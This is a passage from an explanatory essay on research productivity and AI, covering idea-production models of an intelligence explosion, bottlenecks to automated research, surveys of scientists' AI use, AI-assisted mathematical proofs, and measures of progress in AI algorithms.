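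Jones also used the model to explain American growth since the 1950s. Income per person grew by 2% a year. Rising education contributed 0.5 percentage points of this, a larger share of people in work 0.2, better use of people's talents and other resources 0.3, a larger share of workers in research 0.7, and population growth 0.3. The first four have limits, because no more than 100% of people can be educated or employed. If nothing else changes, long-run growth is therefore about 0.3% a year, the part that comes from population growth.

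This forecast is for the distant future. The number of researchers worldwide has kept growing by about 3% a year, and many talented people still have no chance to do research. Jones estimates that bringing in more people from China, India and other emerging economies, more women and more people from poor families could multiply research effort by three or seven. Tripling it would eventually raise incomes by about 40%, and a sevenfold increase would raise them by about 90%. Spread over a century, a 40% gain adds about a third of a percentage point to yearly growth, so it could postpone the slowdown but not prevent it.

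### A tenfold increase in researchers

Suppose that research effort suddenly rises tenfold, through AI or anything else, and then stays at its new level. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the solution of the equation. With a constant number of researchers and today's technology set at 1, it becomes

A^β = 1 + β × (initial growth rate) × (years)

If technology was growing by 1% a year and λ is 1, increasing the number of researchers tenfold initially raises its growth to 10% a year. After ten years with β = 3, A³ = 1 + 3 × 0.10 × 10 = 4. The cube root of 4 is 1.59, so technology has advanced by 59%. Because A³ has quadrupled, each researcher now adds a quarter as much growth, and the growth rate has fallen to 2.5%.

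| Assumptions | Growth at the start | Advance after ten years | Growth after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No increase, β = 3 | 1% | 9% | 0.8% |
| Tenfold increase, β = 3, λ = 1 | 10% | 59% | 2.5% |
| Tenfold increase, β = 3, λ = 0.5 | 3.2% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Tenfold increase, β = 1.5, λ = 0.5 | 3.2% | 30% | 2.1% |

The last row also halves β, because a λ of 0.5 fits past growth only if β is half as large. Over ten years, halving β makes little difference, but duplication cuts the advance by about half.

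A single increase in researchers therefore raises growth temporarily, but the resulting advance in technology is permanent. With λ = 1, growth is back to 1% after 30 years, even though ten times as many people are still doing research. Technology in this case depends only on the total amount of research ever done, so the larger workforce achieves in ten years what the original one would have achieved in a hundred.

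### When better technology adds researchers

AI could do more than raise the number of researchers once. If AI researchers improve the software they run on, the same computer chips can run more of them, and these can improve the software further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models the case in which AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, the quality of the software. Replacing S with A in the idea production function gives

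growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth now speeds up as technology advances if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. With the economy's β of 3 and a λ of 1, each doubling of A takes four times as long as the one before. Progress slows down less than it would with a fixed number of researchers, where each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before.

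In the paper's example of acceleration, λ exceeds β by 0.39. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before it. The growth rate has risen tenfold after nine doublings, or about 17 months.

People were once part of a similar loop. In Jones's account of the very long run, better technology fed a larger population, which had more ideas, so growth accelerated over thousands of years. That loop broke when people in richer societies began to have fewer children, but a fall in birth rates would not break the loop for AI researchers.

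Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that researchers usually test whether λ exceeds β by looking at past growth. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it, the returns to research are high enough for acceleration. But the ratio of λ to β does not determine how fast growth would accelerate. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5 in one field, and they are 0.2 and 0.1 in another. The ratio is 2 in both, but growth rises tenfold after about 7 doublings in the first field and only after 33 in the second. If large numbers of AI researchers mostly duplicate one another's work, an explosion could therefore be slow to develop even where λ exceeds β.

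### Which sectors could accelerate

The loop exists only where progress creates more researchers. Better wheat doesn't produce more wheat breeders, so wheat research would have no such loop even if β were low. Better AI software does increase the number of AI researchers. The relevant β is the one for that software, with progress measured by how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. The β of 3 for the whole economy and the 0.2 for transistors are both weak evidence about its value.

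Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI research meets the condition. They found that the efficiency of training algorithms and the inputs to AI research had both roughly tripled each year. The ratio of λ to β is then about 1, which is the borderline. But people still do part of the research, so acceleration also depends on how much better AI raises total research effort.

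The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining scores on many tests. One estimate is that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since the company launched its coding agent. Compounded, that is a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

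This estimate is a weak basis for ruling out acceleration. The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, but their average includes a period that began with little or no measurable benefit. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. They too think the figure is rising and that acceleration could start soon.

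Assuming a constant β may also be too optimistic over many doublings. In the standard model, diminishing returns slow progress but never halt it, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls a by-product of the simple equation. It suggests that growth might climb to a very high rate and then level off as software approaches its limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these already use half of the chip's capacity, researchers can at most double their efficiency. AI researchers have also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

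Even if AI research accelerates, other fields may not. AI systems might get better at improving algorithms, which they can test quickly, without getting much better at work whose results are harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which speed up AI research, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output.

### Reinvestment in computing

The analysis so far holds the number of chips fixed. If companies spend part of the income from AI on more chips, they can run more AI researchers, and faster growth pays for more research.

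Jones's 2023 slides include a simple model of this kind, in which machines do some research tasks and society buys more machines as it gets richer. Long-run growth is then

growth of A = population growth / (β − automated share of research)

With β = 3 and population growth of 1%, technology grows by 0.33% a year without automation, 0.4% if machines do half of the research and 0.5% if they do all of it. Even full automation makes little difference, because a β of 3 means strongly diminishing returns and people still produce the goods. With β = 0.5, automating half of the research would be enough for growth to explode.

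This result would change if machines also produced goods, including more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2025) review the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one helps the others. Growth explodes if these links and the reinvestment of income are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result means growth would become extremely fast before it met some limit outside the model.

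The result differs from Jones's largely because Jones's formula applies one β to all research, while Davidson and colleagues let software research drive the other sectors. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective probabilities that each feedback loop would sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips, which Forethought considers the most reliable loop, is also likely to be the slowest, because companies have to build factories and power stations.

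### How to count research effort when AI does part of it

Suppose 1,000 people do research and technology grows by 1% a year. If AI researchers then add as much effort as another 9,000 people and growth rises to 3%, growth per human researcher triples. But total effort rises tenfold, so growth per unit of effort falls by 70%.

The number of people is the right denominator for measuring whether each scientist now achieves more. β should be estimated from the total number of researchers, human and AI, because a problem is equally hard whoever solves it. If AI does much of the work, estimating β from the number of humans alone gives too low a value. A forecast that uses this value and also adds AI researchers counts them twice, first as higher research productivity and again as extra researchers.

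One copy of an AI program may do the work of ten people on some tasks and be useless for others, so counting copies does not measure research effort. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the growth rates of people, computing for experiments and computing that runs AI researchers, weighting each by its share of spending. Suppose a laboratory spends 40% of its budget on people, 50% on computing for experiments and 10% on running AI researchers. The number of people grows by 20%, computing for experiments doubles and computing for AI researchers rises tenfold. Using continuously compounded growth rates, the laboratory's research effort almost doubles, although its head count rises by only a fifth.

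The weights are right if the laboratory divides its money so that another dollar would achieve about as much in any of the three uses. A larger problem is that AI companies don't publish how much they spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If statistics leave out an increase like that, the resulting progress will look like higher research productivity.

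Dividing spending by a wage, as Bloom and colleagues do, also no longer gives a reliable count of researchers. The method was meant to exclude better equipment from the count, but some equipment now does research. If the price of computing halves and a company's budget stays the same, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, yet the wage-adjusted figure doesn't change.

### The case for a century of progress in a decade

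In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They note that if the century of progress after 1925 had been compressed into a decade, people would have landed on the moon by mid-1929.

They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast because of more chips, better algorithms and better training. If human effort grows by 4% a year, AI labour grows about 20-fold. As long as AI does little of the world's research, its growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, total effort starts to grow at nearly the AI rate.

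In the idea production function with β = 3 and λ = 1, fitting a century of 1% growth into ten years requires about 60 times today's research effort throughout the decade. With β = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, it requires about 500 times. If AI labour kept multiplying 20-fold a year, it would reach either level within about two years of matching human effort. Diminishing returns therefore don't refute the argument, which doesn't require λ to exceed β as long as AI labour keeps growing for other reasons.

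The weaker part is the comparison of growth rates. It counts every improvement in AI systems' hardware and software as growth in research labour, but counts only the number of human researchers, although they also get better computers and instruments each year. The trends may also not continue, and they depend on one another. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would have less reason to pay for more chips.

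MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be fastest in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as particle physics and drug development. The average rate across all fields might therefore be well below the rate in the fastest fields.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days of that work instantly. The project still takes 10 days, so research speeds up tenfold at most, however many AI researchers there are. A 60-fold speedup would require AI to do more than 98% of the work.

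In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled how automating both production and research would affect growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises their finding that AI could in principle make growth explode, but that the parts of the economy that are hardest to improve would hold it back. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold growth back weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone has to choose the matrix and the hypothesis to test. Growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

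Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tested the idea on American history and found that, within individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Automation helps mainly by moving work from people to these fast-improving machines, and it accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). But as machines make a task cheap, it becomes a smaller part of total costs, so further improvements to it matter less.

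Jones and Tonetti's forecasts vary widely. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites two figures from their paper, output only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, where everything improves as quickly as computer chips, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects at least 30% by then, mainly because it predicts that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

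The two sides therefore disagree more about how long bottlenecks will last than about whether they exist. If the share of research that needs people falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the maximum speed of research doubles each time. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. AI is already taking over some decisions that once seemed to need people. In one comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, an Anthropic model made better choices than human researchers about the next step in AI research 64% of the time.

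Other bottlenecks would remain even if AI made every decision. If a drug takes ten years to develop and clinical trials take six of those years, faster thinking can bring it to patients at most four years sooner. Companies could test many more drugs at once, but they would need enough patients, doctors and money to run the trials.

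## What AI has done so far for scientists' output

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study in 2026 of how scientists use their AI systems. All three sell those systems, and their surveys rely on what scientists say about themselves. Publication records and a few recent results in mathematics and biology provide a check on the surveys.

### Time saved, by scientists' own account

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed more than 600 scientists and analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists use AI every day. They estimated that it saves them just under 7 hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

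A scientist who now does in 40 hours what used to take 47 gets about 18% more done per hour. That is a large gain for one person, but it makes up for only about three years of decline if research productivity falls by 5.1% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the United States.

OpenAI's figure is much higher. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The 251 who also answered a survey estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). If that applied to a whole 40-hour week, the same work would take 76 hours without AI, so the saving would be 36 hours.

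The two estimates are closer than they look because OpenAI asked only about research. Anthropic uses an estimate that scientists spend 63% of their time on other work, such as teaching and reviewing, which leaves about 15 hours of research in a 40-hour week. Without AI, the same research would take 28 hours, so AI saves about 13 hours, nearly twice Google's figure. OpenAI's respondents were probably also more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists, since they had applied for the plan and then volunteered for a survey about it. Google found its respondents through online panels, which may also have attracted frequent AI users.

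Neither survey measured what the scientists produced. According to a Chinese news report, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the reported gains because people are bad at judging their own productivity, and AI enthusiasts are worse at it. About 45% of OpenAI's respondents said the time they spent checking and correcting answers limited the value of AI. In Google's survey, 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking. If the 7 hours saved don't already account for checking, these scientists gain at most about 5 hours.

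Of OpenAI's respondents, 98% expect AI to bring forward an important discovery in their field, and 72% expect it to save at least three years on a discovery that would take ten without it. These are forecasts by people who like the product, and they don't measure whether discoveries have come faster so far.

### Where AI fits into research

The usage records are more reliable than the surveys, because they show what scientists did. In OpenAI's data, more than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing, and 0.4% were requests for AI to carry out a whole research project. After about a third of requests, scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes. So these scientists mostly use ChatGPT as an assistant, and how quickly it gets work done depends on how quickly they work.

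Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude, the company's AI model, and Claude Code, its coding agent. It compares these sessions with how researchers divide their research time. The figures in the table come from a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026).

| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
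|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |

An AI system sorted the sessions. In a test on artificial transcripts, it picked the wrong task about three times in ten, though the broad categories in the table are more reliable.

Gathering data takes more research time than any other task in the table but accounts for only about an eighth of the sessions, and scientists hardly use Claude for most physical work. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated ideas and data gathering as more important to their results than analysis. If AI made every other task instant but didn't speed up data gathering, research would go at most 3.5 times as fast.

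This limit varies by field, because researchers can often download their data in statistics but have to produce them in chemistry. Anthropic's economists calculated that present AI capabilities could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and that automating every step that isn't physical could raise it 15- or 16-fold. They present these numbers as scenarios that depend on their assumptions.

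### Papers by scientists who use AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

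Most of this AI is much older than ChatGPT. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which simplifies data with many variables and which many scientists would call statistics rather than AI. The threefold gap is therefore weak evidence about how today's systems affect a scientist's output.

Comparing AI users with other scientists also overstates what AI did for the users. Scientists with large data sets, good computers and capable assistants are more likely to try AI, and would publish more than their colleagues even without it. Hao and colleagues also identify users by their papers, so a scientist with more papers has more chances to count as a user. Suppose a random 1% of papers use AI, and AI has no effect on anyone's output. A scientist with 30 papers then has a 26% chance of having used AI, and one with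 3 papers has a 3% chance, so the users would look far more productive than everyone else.

Hao and colleagues also compared scientists whose early careers had been similar, and the advantage remained. They conclude that AI contributes to it. That seems likely, but the comparison can't rule out differences that arose later, such as a move to a richer laboratory, and it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to AI.

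A better test would group scientists by something they did not choose because of AI. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, does this by scoring 2,279 heads of research groups on how much physical work they did before 2020, on the theory that AI should help a theorist sooner than a bench scientist. Up to December 2025, the groups that did less physical work showed no detectable gain over the others in papers per year or authors per paper. This may only mean the test came too early. In a survey of quantitative social scientists in early 2026, 20% regularly used coding agents, and most of the growth in use had come since late December.

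Language models seem to have made papers quicker to write. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The study found increases in output of 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the authors' background. The gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among people whose first language isn't English, as we would expect if AI mainly saves time on prose. The study also found that complicated language, which used to go with better papers, now goes with weaker ones.

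### Narrower topics

Hao and colleagues are also known for reporting that AI shrinks the range of topics in science by 4.63%. They represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how far a sample of papers spreads out. Samples of papers that used AI were 4.63% less spread out than samples of other papers.

The number compares AI papers with other papers, though writers often quote it as a change over time. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, and they can narrow the range of topics science covers only if scientists give up other subjects to write them. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, which is a reason to expect such a shift if AI use keeps growing. The scientists in Google's survey also reported a move towards safer questions.

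It is unclear whether papers that use AI are less original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that they scored higher on measures of novelty and were cited more, especially where researchers had adapted AI to their own field. Castellacci and colleagues say that novelty, disruption and breakthroughs have not risen to match the growth in publications. But for disruption they cite Park and colleagues, whose data end in 2010, and for breakthroughs they cite work from 2011 and 2020. None of these sources could show an effect of ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022.

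### Theorems

In mathematics, a single result can matter more than many papers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written by hand, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

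Alpöge guided the work for months. By contrast, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Even Alpöge may not have been the main contributor by the end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

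An AI discovery can matter greatly to theory and still have little practical use, as a recent proof about the 3SUM problem shows. The problem asks whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to zero. The best methods took a number of steps roughly proportional to the square of the list's length, and much of the field's theory rested on the assumption that no method could lower that exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted the assumption by reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. For now, the result has almost no practical benefit for anyone who has to search a list, because even with a billion numbers it saves less than 2% of the steps, assuming each step takes as long as before.

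The formalization of the classification of finite simple groups gives the best information on how many people an AI-assisted project involved and how long it took. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to turn the whole proof into 43.1 million lines of computer-checkable Lean code in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people, four of them as core contributors. The team also found a flaw in one published argument and had to work around it.

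If all 31 people worked on it throughout, they put in about two years of work. Fifty agents running day and night for 24 days would add 28,800 hours, or about 14 working years. On that illustrative count, the AI supplied about seven times as much labour as the people, and output per unit of total effort rose much less than output per person.

An earlier checking project is a fairer comparison for Axiom's 24 days than the decades that the original proof took, because Axiom had to check the proof, not discover it. Fifteen people spent six years putting one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, into computer-checkable form by hand. In 2026 a team of six used AI to do the same for that theorem and three more in about seven months, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. If everyone worked full-time, the first project took 90 person-years and the second took three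 and a half. The later team probably had an easier start, since proof languages now come with large libraries of mathematics already in computer-checkable form.

These cases are the strongest evidence that AI has raised output per scientist, but they are a selected sample, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they fail to solve. The counts of people and days also leave out the cost of computing, so nobody outside the companies can say how much it now costs to prove a theorem.

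### Laboratory work

Checking a proposed protein takes much longer than checking a proof. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models can design new proteins, a task for which biologists usually use specialised AI systems. Specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. When laboratories made and tested the proteins, about 11% bound to their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

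At that rate, a laboratory has to test about nine designs to find one that binds. Producing designs twice as fast would not change this, because the tests would take just as long. A model whose designs worked 22% of the time would double the number of successes from the same experiments. In laboratory science, more accurate predictions therefore help more than faster ones. Binding is also only an early step toward a medicine, and most proteins that bind to a target will never become one.

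Scientists are already running into this limit. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of respondents to Google's survey said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than two years earlier. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 12 hypotheses a year and can test 10. If AI helps it think of 24, it still tests 10, and its backlog grows by 14 a year instead of 2. The laboratory benefits only if it can now choose 10 better hypotheses to test.

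Robots could do more of the testing, but James Zou told Hall that only a limited range of real experiments can be automated, mostly in chemistry. Zou is a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI. Animal work is much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Money and staff were already short before AI arrived. In OpenAI's survey, 52% of scientists named a lack of time or staff as a limit, 44% named funding, and 26% named the difficulty of validating or reproducing results.

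### More papers and more progress

In the 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it might. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they review, progress stayed constant or slowed. They compare speeding up the production of papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

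They argue that scientists' limited attention slows progress. They cite Chu and Evans's work on crowded fields, where new papers rarely displace the leading ones, and expect AI to worsen the crowding by making papers easier to produce.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread errors. Even before ChatGPT, faulty use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose Covid-19, none led to a clinically useful tool. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one invented reference per 277 papers in early 2026, up from one per 2,828 in 2023.

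Their last worry is that AI predicts without explaining. Astronomers who believed that the sun circles the earth could predict the planets' positions well, and they corrected each new discrepancy by adding another small circle to the orbits. A simpler explanation eventually replaced their model, and they would not have reached it by improving the predictions. A scientist with an accurate AI model might likewise see no reason to look for a better theory.

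The argument about attention fits academic science, where papers compete for readers. It explains much less of the decline in industry, where engineers can make a denser chip whether or not anyone notices their papers. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that easy discoveries came first, arguing that new tools keep opening new fields. That is a fair reply for science as a whole, but it doesn't explain declining productivity within single technologies. AI could also ease the bottleneck by helping scientists evaluate papers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that use AI to find mistakes in papers, and more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review.

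### Solved problems and understanding

Mathematicians have a similar complaint, though theirs isn't about bad papers. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want.

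The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two months later, illustrates their point. Written out, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician twenty years to read at 50 pages every working day. McBurnett quotes the British mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson expects extracting the proof's ideas to take years.

Solving a hard problem used to be a good proxy for progress, because the person who solved it nearly always had to understand something new and could then teach it to others. With AI, a problem can be solved without anyone gaining that understanding. The Fields medallist Terence Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for digesting the proof, which includes explaining it, checking it and finding the version that shows why the result is true.

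How much research productivity in mathematics has risen now depends on how it is measured. The number of problems solved per mathematician has jumped, but mathematicians' understanding may have risen only a little so far, since people still read at the same speed. AI may also help people understand results faster, and the flaw that Axiom's team found in the classification shows that machine checking can teach experts something about their own proofs. For economic growth, understanding matters mainly when people have to build on a result, since an algorithm runs just as well if nobody knows why it works.

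### Which causes of the decline AI relieves

Of the possible causes of falling research productivity, AI has most visibly eased the burden of knowledge. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited by Torres, says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. No mathematician has mastered all of that, and a team of specialists would have had trouble combining it. The evidence outside mathematics is thinner. Scientists in Google's survey said AI gives them more insights from other fields. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers had 19% fewer authors, and that young scientists who used AI led their first project after 7.3 years instead of 8.7. But these results could reflect the same differences between users and non-users that inflate the publication figures, and Fourie found no change in team size.

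AI might also compensate for less able recruits. In experiments on writing and coding, it helped less skilled workers most. Research may be different, because scientists must judge which of an AI system's many suggestions are worth a year of work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* suggests that experienced researchers may be best at this. Nobody has yet shown that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak scientists.

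Crowding within fields and the incentive to do safe work have probably increased, because scientists can write papers faster, AI draws them to subjects with plenty of data, and universities still count publications.

AI has solved some mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Whether such problems now take less effort to solve is unknown without a count of all the effort, including the computing. In laboratory science, AI has so far mostly sped up reading, writing, coding and analysis. Few economists blame the decline in research productivity on slow writing or coding, so saving time on them raises output only once. The experiments that each new drug or material requires remain as slow and expensive as before.

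## Research on AI itself as a test

Research on AI is the most direct test of whether AI can reverse the fall in research productivity. AI researchers test their systems constantly, so they have better records of progress than most scientists. The money and computing used to advance AI have grown much faster than research on chips or crops. AI systems also do a large part of AI research, while in most other sciences they mainly help people read, write and analyse data.

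### Before AI did any of the research

Research productivity in machine learning was falling before AI systems could contribute much to the research. In 2020 Besiroglu studied the field much as Bloom and colleagues had studied chips. As What's New Under the Sun explains, Besiroglu measured research effort by the number of different people who published papers on a topic. Besiroglu measured progress by scores on standard tests, such as how accurately a program classifies a fixed set of images. Research effort grew, but scores did not visibly improve any faster, so each person contributed less to progress than before.

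Test scores are an awkward measure of progress because they can't exceed 100%. A program that improves from 80% to 90% has halved its errors, but halving them again adds only five points. Counting authors is also difficult. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that a narrow count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work drives progress, while a broad one includes people whose work doesn't. This distorts the trend if the two groups grow at different rates.

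AI research also shows signs of a growing burden of knowledge. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that team sizes and citations per AI paper rose between 1983 and 2023. Benjamin Jones found similar growth in the size of the teams behind American patents.

The inputs have kept growing since Besiroglu's study. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing every year and that spending on it grows about 2.5-fold. The computing used for the largest training runs has therefore grown roughly fourfold a year for a decade. At that rate, it increases about 4,000-fold in six years.

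Growth in the number of researchers is harder to measure, but it has been far slower. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, according to *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026). More than half of the researchers who moved between branches of computer science moved into AI.

### Algorithmic efficiency

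One way to measure progress in AI is by the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a system took 600 units of computing to train last year and an equally good one takes 100 today, algorithmic efficiency has risen sixfold. Ho and colleagues estimated roughly that yearly rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which put many different tests on a common scale. Genewein and colleagues cite older work on image recognition that found a gain of about threefold a year.

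Like TFP, algorithmic efficiency is a remainder that includes every improvement more computing doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to split it up by training small models with different combinations of designs and data sets, using one publicly known design and one public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. A count of people who publish papers on new designs would therefore miss many of those responsible for the progress.

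These gains multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, much less than Ho and colleagues' sixfold. Patel and Han studied only the first stage of training, which explains some of the gap. Their models were also very small, and some improvements help only large ones.

Growth in computing can look like progress in algorithms. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at Forethought, illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A new design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but a run with 100,000 times as much computing four times as efficient. If the design is invented long before companies can afford the larger run, the later gain will be credited to algorithms even though it came from more computing. Davidson thinks this error is small in companies' own figures, because they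 probably measure progress every few months and computing doesn't grow much in that time.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. That figure covers training the finished models, but researchers also use computing for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithms can therefore account for most of the progress even if finding better ones takes more and more computing.

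### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage developers call pretraining. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text outside its training data. Developers often convert this number into perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A perplexity of 2 means the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a coin toss.

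In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's internal loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. Past scaling would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of computing than the last.

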